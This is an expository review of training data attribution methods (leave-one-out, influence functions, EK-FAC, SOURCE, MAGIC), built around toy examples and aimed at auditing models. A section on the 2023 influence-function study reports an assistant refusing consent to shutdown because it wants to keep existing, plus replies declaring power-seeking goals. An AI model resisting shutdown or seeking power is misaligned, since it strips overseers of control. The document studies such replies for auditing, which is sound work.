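# Can the influence of a single training document on a model's behavior be isolated?

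## What it means to isolate one document's influence

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a collection of texts, each called a training document. Training data attribution is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to trace a model's behavior to particular training documents. Much of this research ranks documents or estimates the effect of a set of them. Isolating the influence of a single document is harder because all the documents change the same set of numbers in the model, which contains no separate record of each document's effect.

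### How a model learns from documents

Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. For each position in a document, the model gives every possible next word a probability. The loss measures the model's error, and it is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of documents.

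A model with one parameter illustrates the procedure. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model can only output a single guess, θ. Let the loss on a number x be (θ − x)². The average loss over the four numbers has the gradient 2(θ − 5), which is zero when θ is 5, the mean. If θ starts at 0, the gradient is −10. With steps of one tenth of the gradient, θ moves to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5. All four numbers affect every step, and no part of the final value can be attributed to any one of them.

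Large models learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen to shape its behavior. In fine-tuning, one training document is one example, usually a prompt with its response.

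### Cause, prediction and removal

If we remove the 8 from the four numbers and retrain, the guess falls from 5 to 4, the mean of 2, 4 and 6. The 8 therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 1. A document's leave-one-out effect is the change in a behavior measure when we retrain the model without that document. A behavior measure is a number that represents the behavior under study. Here it is the guess, but for a language model it might be the log-probability of a certain answer or the rate of misaligned replies over a set of prompts.

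In symbols close to those of Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, let θ* be the parameters that come out of training on all the data and θ*₋z the parameters that come out of training without the document z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a behavior measure B is

B(θ*₋z) − B(θ*).

For the 8, this gives 4 − 5 = −1, which is negative because including the 8 raised the guess. Removing the 2 gives +1, removing the 4 gives +1/3, and removing the 6 gives −1/3.

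The leave-one-out effect is a prediction about one document chosen in advance. People who want to isolate influence often have a different goal. They may want to know which documents caused a behavior, or to remove a document's effect from a trained model. All of this is easy in the four-number model. Anyone who knows the mean, the count and the unwanted number can remove the 8 without retraining: (4 × 5 − 8) / 3 = 4. No such formula exists for a neural network, where each training step starts from the parameters left by all the earlier steps.

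Predicting the effect of removing a document may also fail to show whether that document helped cause a behavior. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from the pair. A document's resemblance to the model's output is even weaker evidence of cause. *DataDignity* (2026), which introduces a method for finding documents that may support a model's answer, warns that a high rank is evidence of support within the documents searched, not a causal claim about training.

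These differences matter to anyone who audits a model for harmful or unintended behavior. An auditor who finds a misaligned behavior wants to find the data that caused it, because that data may have taught the model other things that tests haven't found, and may also be used to train the next model. The developer wants to remove the behavior, preferably without retraining the model.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language. The team came to suspect fine-tuning examples in which the prompt had been translated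 into English but the response had not, and later found such examples in the data. This is good evidence about the kind of data responsible, but it does not measure how the model would have behaved without those examples, let alone without any one of them.

In the other, harmless case, OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI also found many goblin examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so the source was a reward signal plus a large set of documents. It dropped the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt, which suppresses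 the habit without removing what the model learned.

### Why nobody retrains once per document

Retraining a model without one document would directly test predictions about that document's influence. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a review of methods and their uses, rates retraining as the most accurate approach but infeasible for large language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their open model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and cost about $2.75 million. Midtraining, a short stage near the end of pretraining, used 236 million documents. Repeating the full run once for each of these documents would cost about $650 trillion and occupy the cluster for 36 million years. Saving the parameters just before midtraining and repeating only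 that stage, which took about a day and a half, would still occupy the cluster for nearly a million years.

Researchers can therefore measure leave-one-out effects only for a few documents, mostly in small models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test for 50 training examples on GPT2-small. Two models trained on the same data differ by chance, so the test averaged over 50 random seeds. Each seed required one model trained on everything and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tests larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, by replaying a recorded training run with one sequence left out and measuring the change in loss on 64 other sequences. It does this for 50 sequences per model. Every claim that a method requiring less compute predicts the effect of single documents rests on comparisons of about this size or on other kinds of evidence.

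### Behavior, intervention and process

Unlimited computing power would not settle everything, however. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that "the influence of a document" has no value until three things are fixed: the behavior measured, the intervention on the document, and the training process that follows the intervention. They write the influence of document k on a query q (a test input) as

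I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)].

B is the behavior measure, θ denotes the actual model's parameters, and θₖ denotes the parameters obtained by applying the chosen intervention to document k and then running the chosen process. E is the average over the randomness of training. In leave-one-out, for example, the intervention is removing the document and the process is retraining the model.

The four numbers show why each choice matters, with no approximation anywhere.

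- **Behavior.** Let the measure be the squared error at guessing 5, in place of the guess itself. Removing the 2 and removing the 8 now have the same effect, a rise from 0 to 1, although they push the guess in opposite directions.
- **Intervention.** Count the 8 twice instead of removing it. The mean becomes 5.6, a change of 0.6 and not of 1.
- **Process.** Remove the 8, but start from the trained guess of 5 and take a single step on the remaining numbers. The guess moves to 4.8 and not to 4.

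Real models require more choices about how to change the training data and how to retrain. Even "remove the document" is ambiguous when the data contains copies. Ettinger and colleagues repeated some of their best web text up to seven times, so a researcher would have to decide whether to remove one copy or all of them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting (making an example count for more in the loss) and rewriting the same fine-tuning examples. Bae and colleagues distinguish between retraining from a random start and retraining from the already trained parameters, which give the same result in simple models but generally not in neural networks.

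Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They chose a simple classifier, regularized logistic regression, because its loss has a single lowest point and they could compute the effects of removal and upweighting accurately. Each run had 20,000 training images. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 of those images by influence, changed one of the three choices and ranked them again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

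| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Shared among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | loss on the query / logit of the query | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | leave-one-out / upweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | leave-one-out / upweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
| Process | one step / five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Process | one step / re-optimization | 0.043 | 38% |

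A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. The loss depends on the scores of all the classes, so a training image can raise the correct class's score and still increase the loss by raising a wrong class's score more. This effect is enough to reorder much of the list. For the intervention, agreement was nearly perfect when the added weight was tiny, and dropped to 0.771 when it was very large. For comparison, each image ordinarily has a weight of 0.00005 in an average over 20,000 images.

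The rankings differed most when the process changed from a single training step to re-optimization. A single step measures the immediate effect of one image, whereas re-optimization also includes how the other images counteract that effect until the parameters settle. The two rankings had almost nothing in common, with an agreement of 0.043. This comparison is a little less clean than the others because the re-optimization ranking came from a formula for an infinitesimal upweighting, not from actual retraining, but an error in the formula is unlikely to explain such low agreement in so simple a model.

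Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs. Comparing loss with logit gave 0.501, and comparing one step with re-optimization gave 0.058, both similar to the earlier results. The result for leave-one-out and upweighting fell to about zero, and the two disagreed on the direction of the effect for roughly nine images in ten. This last result is somewhat suspect because, as Bae and colleagues point out, retraining a network without an example when it has not finished training mostly shows the effect of training for longer. If both interventions only continued an unfinished run, they would produce this pattern regardless of what the image had contributed.

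Two attribution methods can rank the same documents differently without either being wrong, because they may estimate different quantities. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch, and they use "approximation error" for the distance between an estimate and the exact value of the quantity it is meant to estimate. Bae and colleagues had made a similar point about influence functions, which are formulas that estimate a document's effect from gradients. In neural networks, these estimates often match leave-one-out retraining poorly but closely match a different, well-defined quantity. An accurate estimate of that other quantity is of little use to an auditor who needs to know what removing a document would do.

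The behavior measure is the choice an auditor controls most directly, and it made a large difference in an experiment on a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of science questions, including 500 with wrong answers and another 500 with explanations that belonged to different questions. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods and scored how well each ranking brought the faulty ones to the top, where 1 is perfect and random order gets about 0.1. For wrong answers, measures based on the answer's logit scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. One method, which compares the gradients of the query and the training example, scored 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the difference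 between the answer's logit and the highest other logit.

These scores are for groups of 500 planted examples, not the leave-one-out effect of any single example. They do show that an audit can measure the wrong quantity even if it computes influence exactly. Audits usually measure the loss averaged over a whole response, which mixes the few words that carry the answer with the many that surround it. An auditor of misaligned replies must similarly choose between the log-probability of one harmful reply and the rate of such replies across many prompts, and a document that raises one may not raise the other.

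## Influence functions: estimating one document's effect from gradients

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a document without retraining the model. The method comes from robust statistics, the study of how strongly individual data points can affect an estimate, and Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017. It replaces full removal with a very small change in the document's weight in the training loss. We calculate how a slight increase in that weight would shift the trained parameters, and then how that shift would change the behavior measure. The calculation uses only the finished model and its training data.

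### Deriving the formula

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, set out the derivation in full. Training looks for the parameters that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N documents. Suppose we give one document z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. If ε is 0, this is the original training loss. If ε is 1/N, the document counts twice, and if ε is −1/N, it drops out. The best parameters depend on the weight, so we write them as θ*(ε).

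At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Now we raise ε slightly above 0. The document's term adds a small push, and the parameters have to move until the gradient of J cancels it. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, gives the change in J's gradient for any small move of the parameters. The move must therefore satisfy H (dθ*/dε) = −∇L(z, θ*), which gives

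dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the shift in the parameters per unit of added weight. To find the effect on a behavior measure B, we multiply the shift by the gradient of B, which lists how fast B changes with each parameter. The result is the influence score:

I(z) = −∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The raised T means that we multiply matching entries of two lists and add up the products.

The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), describes how the document pushes on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The parameters move until the slope of the training loss cancels the push, so they move farther in directions where the loss curves less. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same push moves the parameters 100 times as far in the second direction. The behavior gradient, ∇B(θ*), then picks out the part of the movement that affects the behavior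 under study.

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would raise the behavior measure. If the measure is the log-probability of a harmful reply, documents with positive scores promote that reply. If the measure is the loss on a test example, a positive score means the document hurts performance on that example, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call such a document harmful. Removing a document changes its weight by −1/N, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is −I(z)/N. Papers differ on the sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, leave out the minus sign because their score describes removing a document instead of adding weight to it.

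We can check the formula on the four numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, where we know the right answer. The trained guess is 5, and the average squared error has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so H is 2. The gradient of the loss on the 8 is 2(5 − 8) = −6. If the behavior measure is the guess itself, its gradient is 1, and the influence score of the 8 is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3. Removing the 8 means adding a weight of −1/4 to it, so the formula predicts that the guess will fall by 0.75. It actually falls by 1, from 5 to 4.

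The gap comes from treating a full removal as a tiny change. For this model, the exact response to the weight is the curve θ*(ε) = (5 + 8ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function follows the tangent line at ε = 0, which differs from the curve at ε = −1/4, where the number is fully removed. The formula recovers three quarters of the true effect for each of the four numbers, so it ranks them correctly. With N numbers, it would recover a fraction 1 − 1/N, so for a million numbers the error would be one part in a million. So in a large training set, treating the removal of a single document as a tiny change is rarely the main problem.

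A straight-line estimate can also miss an effect completely. If the behavior measure is the squared error in guessing 5, its gradient at the trained guess is zero, so all four numbers score zero. But removing the 2 or the 8 would raise this error from 0 to 1.

Reusing the formula for another document takes little computation because only one of its factors depends on the document. We can multiply the behavior gradient by the inverse Hessian once, save the result, and take its dot product with each document's gradient.

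### Where neural networks violate the assumptions

The derivation requires a loss with a single lowest point and a training run that reached it. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition. They often have more parameters than the data can determine, so many parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Moving from one such setting to another doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Which setting a run reaches depends partly on its random starting point.

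Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing power or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. The gradient is then not zero, although the derivation assumes it is. The loss may also curve downward in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted movement.

Researchers repair the formula in two ways. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values but keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. In symbols, G is the average over the training data of JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ. Here Jᵢ records how the outputs on document i change with each parameter, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the losses in common use, G never has negative curvature, although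 it can still have zero curvature. To deal with the zeros, researchers add a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. With θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped, the repaired formula is

I(z) = −∇B(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

where the I next to λ is the identity matrix. Damping always makes the formula computable, but it also changes the estimate. In the four-number model, a λ of 2 would double the curvature from 2 to 4 and halve the predicted effect of removing the 8, from 0.75 to 0.375.

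Early tests of the repaired formula went badly. As Bae and colleagues recount, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with retraining in 2020 and called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous". Their accuracy varied with the width and depth of the network, the test example and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In 2024, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reported poor results in most of its tests on fine-tuned models. Many researchers stopped comparing their scores with retraining and instead checked whether the scores could find deliberately corrupted examples. Finding such examples is useful for filtering data, but a method can do this without predicting the effect of any one document.

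### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, which arise from replacing a curve with a straight line and from computing the inverse only approximately. The other three are differences in what is being estimated:

- Retraining usually begins from the original starting point, while the influence function describes a change around the trained parameters.
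- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
- Retraining from a model that stopped early includes the effect of training for longer.

To measure these parts, the team trained each model, deleted one random training example, retrained, and recorded how much the model's outputs changed under each version of the problem, repeating this for 20 examples. In logistic regression all five parts were small, so the influence function predicted the effect of retraining well. In every kind of neural network tested, the calculation errors were much smaller than the differences in what was being estimated. Stopping training early accounted for the largest part of the mismatch in one of these networks, a small language model (a two-layer transformer trained for 10 passes over the Penn Treebank text collection).

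The team then defined the quantity that the repaired formula does estimate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(outputs on zᵢ at θ, outputs on zᵢ at θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The middle term changes the weight of document z, as before. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the existing model. For the usual losses, the D term has the same effect as training the model on its own current predictions instead of the original answers. The last term penalizes movement of the parameters. The response describes how the model would change if we changed one document's weight while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to their current values. Because the existing parameters are the best solution when ε is 0, the definition makes sense even for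 a model that never finished training.

We can use the four numbers to see how much the choice of quantity can matter. Training started from a guess of 0 and reached 2.44 after three steps. Suppose it stopped there and we want to know the effect of the 8.

| Calculation | Change from 2.44 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the three steps from 0 without the 8 | −0.49 |
| Continue from 2.44 without the 8 until the guess settles | +1.56 |
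| Proximal Bregman response, without damping | −1.85 |
| Influence function, without damping | −1.39 |

Continuing without the 8 raises the guess because the remaining numbers average 4 and the guess had not yet reached that average. We can therefore learn very little about the 8 from this increase. The influence function has the right sign and is again three quarters of the proximal Bregman response. But it is nearly three times the leave-one-out effect, which, when training stops early, means the effect of repeating the original run without the 8. MAGIC, a later method, avoids this discrepancy by differentiating through the training run.

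Real networks show the same pattern. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the change in test loss after deleting an example, using networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear match.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
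|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

A few extreme deletions probably produced the correlation of −0.55, since the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01. With about 20 deletions per network, the retraining columns are best read as showing no dependable relationship. The match with the proximal Bregman response is much too strong to be due to chance.

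Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are still suitable for finding influential or mislabeled examples, since those uses don't depend on exact retraining. They also think an analyst would want to exclude the effect of longer training. They fairly defend using the scores to find documents, but they give up the claim that a score predicts the effect of deleting one. Some later users accept that limit. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, interprets a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

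*LoRIF* reports somewhat better results from a more careful leave-one-out test on a language model. The test measured the effects of deleting single training sequences, averaged over many runs of GPT2-small. Scores from LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses the gradients, had a correlation of 0.36 with those effects. The experiment used only 1,024 training sequences, so each had an unusually large influence on the result. A correlation of 0.36 would help someone decide which documents to examine, but it is far too low to support a claim about any particular one.

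### Making the inverse affordable

Even the repaired formula is impossible to compute directly for a large model. The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters would need a matrix with more than 10²¹ entries. The older solution, an algorithm called LiSSA, avoids constructing the matrix by approximating the answer through repeated corrections. It often needs thousands of them, each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the process has to start again for every behavior.

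EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses three steps to replace the matrix with a much smaller description that is easy to invert.

1. It ignores curvature between different layers of the network, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is a product of two numbers, the signal entering the weight and the error signal coming back from the layer's output. EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent, and it can then build the layer's matrix from one small table for the inputs and another for the outputs.
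3. The two tables determine a set of directions in which to measure curvature. EK-FAC measures the average squared gradient along each direction and uses these measurements in place of the values that the independence assumption would imply.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The two tables have 17 million, and the corrected values add another 4 million. Damping only requires adding λ to each corrected value before dividing by it. However, EK-FAC leaves out all interactions between layers and most interactions between directions within a layer.

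Once the inverse has been dealt with, computing the gradient of every candidate document takes the most compute. For a whole pretraining corpus, it takes about as much as pretraining did. Storing the gradients is hardly easier, because one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). The paper's method compresses each gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes and takes about a quarter of a second per example on one NVIDIA B200 processor. At that speed, 1,024 of these processors could handle 236 million examples, the number of documents in Olmo 3's midtraining stage, in about 16 hours if the documents were of similar length.

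Speed is no longer the main obstacle, but accuracy is harder to establish at this size. Heo and colleagues compared several methods with actual retraining on GPT-2 and found that EK-FAC did best among those that can be applied to models with billions of parameters. They removed sets of examples, so the results are weak evidence about single examples. Retraining the larger models was impractical, so they judged their compressed scores by how closely these matched the uncompressed EK-FAC scores, which would not reveal an error shared by both.

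### The first use on large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest network in earlier work was an image model with 300 million parameters. The team, mostly at Anthropic, studied four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and they measured behavior as the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Each training document was a sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the pretraining data.

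The team checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response, because retraining would have taken too much compute and the formula does not estimate its result. On small standard datasets, and on five queries for the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the response about as well as LiSSA did and took far less time. Both did better than comparing the gradients of the query and the document without correcting for curvature. The sequences that the uncorrected comparison ranked highest had no visible connection to the query. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the proximal Bregman response captures what happens in training. They expected the method to miss changes that reorganize a network, such as the formation of a new internal mechanism.

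The evidence for the larger models is less direct. The team chose six queries that complete famous passages and confirmed that the highest-ranked sequences contained those passages, which shows that the method can find copied text in a very large collection. Some of the scores were tiny, however. For the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a book review that quotes the sentence in full, and its score was 0.009. A low score doesn't show that a document is irrelevant, because the data probably contain many other copies of the sentence, and one more copy has little effect on a model that can already reproduce it.

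### How concentrated the influence was

Grosse and colleagues scaled their scores so that a score of 1 means adding one copy of the sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1. Adding a copy would therefore multiply the completion's probability by e raised to the power of the score, which is about 2.7 for a score of 1, 1.1 for a score of 0.1, and 1.01 for a score of 0.01.

Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model and plotted the highest scores for eight queries. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1. Making a completion a million times more likely would take about 140 sequences that each scored 0.1, if their effects added up. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences together rather than from one or a handful.

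The influence was still very unequal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000 sequences, so even at 52% they average about a thousandth of a percent each. The team acknowledges that these percentages are rough because they leave out negative influence. If many small positive and negative scores mostly cancel out, counting only the positive ones exaggerates the contribution of the sequences with small scores and makes the top sequences look less important than they are.

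Larger models tended to have lower top scores, and their influential sequences were related to the query in a different way. The next table gives examples of highly ranked sequences for four queries based on replies from an early AI assistant.

| Query | 810-million-parameter model | 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a deal that trades harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681: a comment containing the phrase "race to the bottom" | 0.126: a passage on designing the goals of an AI agent |
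| Planning to make a large number of paperclips | 0.910: the word "paper" repeated many times | 0.075: an article on machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves |
| Declaring a goal of gaining power and resources | 0.229: text about a Minecraft server and its hostile players | 0.088: an article on machines with a wish to preserve themselves |
| Describing Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | 2.570: a note about the band Nickelback | 0.096: a satire about Brexit |

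The influential sequences for the smallest model mostly share words with the query, while those for the largest model share a theme with it. The score of 2.570 would mean that one extra copy of the Nickelback note makes the whole completion 13 times as likely. The completion also mentions Nickelback, and the influence came mostly from the shared words. A single document can have a large estimated effect in a small model, but linear estimates are least reliable for large effects.

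### The shutdown query

One query is directly relevant to misaligned behavior. The user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would rather continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with this exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the human crew to stay. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

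For the queries about paperclips and about gaining power, the largest model's most influential training sequences were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's replies. They concluded that the model was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at an abstract level rather than working out a plan of its own. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan might draw on so many sequences that none would rank near the top.

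The study provides limited evidence about the cause of such replies. The team searched only part of the pretraining data and calculated influence through only some of the model's layers, leaving out the attention layers, which pass information between words. It also excluded sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. Nobody knows whether those sequences reflect an error in the method or a real effect that is hard to interpret.

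The most important limit is that Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, while the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They warn that their results concern how a reply became part of the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that reply instead of another, which is what an auditor of a deployed assistant usually wants to know. Influence functions can be computed for fine-tuning examples too, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* does so using EK-FAC. But the data determine even less of the outcome in fine-tuning, and the result depends heavily on the model's starting point and the training algorithm, neither of which the formula accounts for.

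### What an auditor can do with the scores

An auditor who applies influence functions to a misaligned reply gets a list of training documents ranked by their estimated influence on it. The list is most useful when the top documents have something in common, as the articles on AI risk did, because the auditor can then search for similar data by other means. The list can also suggest follow-up tests. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sequences and calculated the influence each would have, without retraining the model. They found that a sentence such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" had a strong influence on a query in the same order, but a much weaker one if the name came first. An auditor could edit a highly ranked document in the same way to see which part of it produces the score.

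The list may also omit documents that clearly matter. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which Ruis and colleagues examined models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents containing the answer to a factual question appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Some scores also don't translate into probabilities. Many researchers, including Sindlinger and colleagues, divide each gradient by its length so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate the list. The score then measures only how closely two gradients align and no longer estimates how much the behavior would change.

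Where the scores keep their scale, deleting the highest-scoring sequence would probably have little effect. If a harmful completion has a probability of one in 1,000, removing a sequence with a score of 0.1 would lower it to about 0.9 in 1,000, assuming the estimate is right. To find out whether the high-scoring sequences caused the behavior, the auditor would have to retrain the model without them, as Sindlinger and colleagues did in small models for selected facts and points of grammar. Because each sequence's estimated effect is so small, the auditor would have to remove many documents at once.

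## Differentiating through training, and the noise between training runs

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can't account for when the model saw a document or how much training followed. Unrolled differentiation accounts for both by giving one document an adjustable weight, following that weight's effect through every training step, and calculating how fast the final parameters change as the weight changes. The calculation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, so early stopping isn't a problem.

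### Following one document through the run

Let w be the weight of document z in the loss, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if we remove the document. Let θₜ be the parameters before step t, and let rₜ = dθₜ/dw be their response to the weight. The response is zero until the model first trains on z. For plain gradient descent with step size η and n documents per batch, the chain rule then gives

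rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − (η/n) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The last term appears only when the batch contains z. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use the same recursion with the opposite sign, because their weight describes removal.

The last term is the document's direct effect on the parameters, and the first term carries forward its effects from earlier steps. The document's effect fades where the loss curves strongly, because later steps pull the parameters back, but persists where the loss is nearly flat. After the final step T, the predicted leave-one-out effect on a behavior measure B is −∇B(θ_T)ᵀ r_T.

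We can trace the effect of the 8 through the short run on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, which took the guess from 0 to 2.44 in three steps. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step shrinks the effects of earlier steps to 0.8 of their size.

| Step | Guess before the step | Direct push from the 8 | Part that remains after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
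| 3 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The remaining parts add up to 0.85, so the method predicts that removing the 8 would lower the guess from 2.44 to 1.59. Repeating the three steps with the 8's weight at zero gives 1.54, a fall of 0.90. The influence function predicted a fall of 1.39. (The leave-one-out effect of −0.49 in the earlier table comes from averaging over the three remaining numbers. A weight of zero leaves the update dividing by four.)

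If training continued, the response would settle at 0.75, the value the influence function gives at the minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat, if the step size shrinks suitably, the run settles at a local minimum, and some further conditions hold. In their test on a small regression problem, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Developers usually stop training large language models well before they settle at a minimum, so the two methods can disagree for these models.

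### Approximating the run in segments

The exact calculation uses the parameters from every step, and storing them all is impractical for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), introduced a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters. Over a segment of K steps, a push in a direction with curvature σ moves the parameters in proportion to

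(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

When the curvature is high, this is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. When the curvature is low, it is close to ηK, because training ends before the parameters can move any farther. With one segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), so the length of training determines the damping, which researchers otherwise have to choose. For the three-step run above, one segment gives 0.80 instead of the exact 0.85.

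Using several segments lets SOURCE handle models trained in stages. It can estimate how much of a pretraining document's effect survives fine-tuning, which an auditor of a finished assistant would want to know. SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of data points better than earlier methods did, especially for models whose training stopped early or happened in stages.

SOURCE did much worse in a test of finding the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. On facts about made-up functions, SOURCE recovered fewer than 35% of the right documents, even when only one document taught each fact. EK-FAC, which uses only the finished model, recovered 70% in that case. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble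 with gradient-based methods to scoring every word of a document when only a few words carry the fact. Following the training run more closely would not fix that problem.

### MAGIC and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly for one particular run. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same document weights always produce the same model. They start from the behavior gradient at the end of training and step backward through the run, computing at each step how the final behavior depends on the parameters at that point and on each document in the batch. One backward pass scores every document for one behavior, whereas the forward recursion would need a separate pass for each document.

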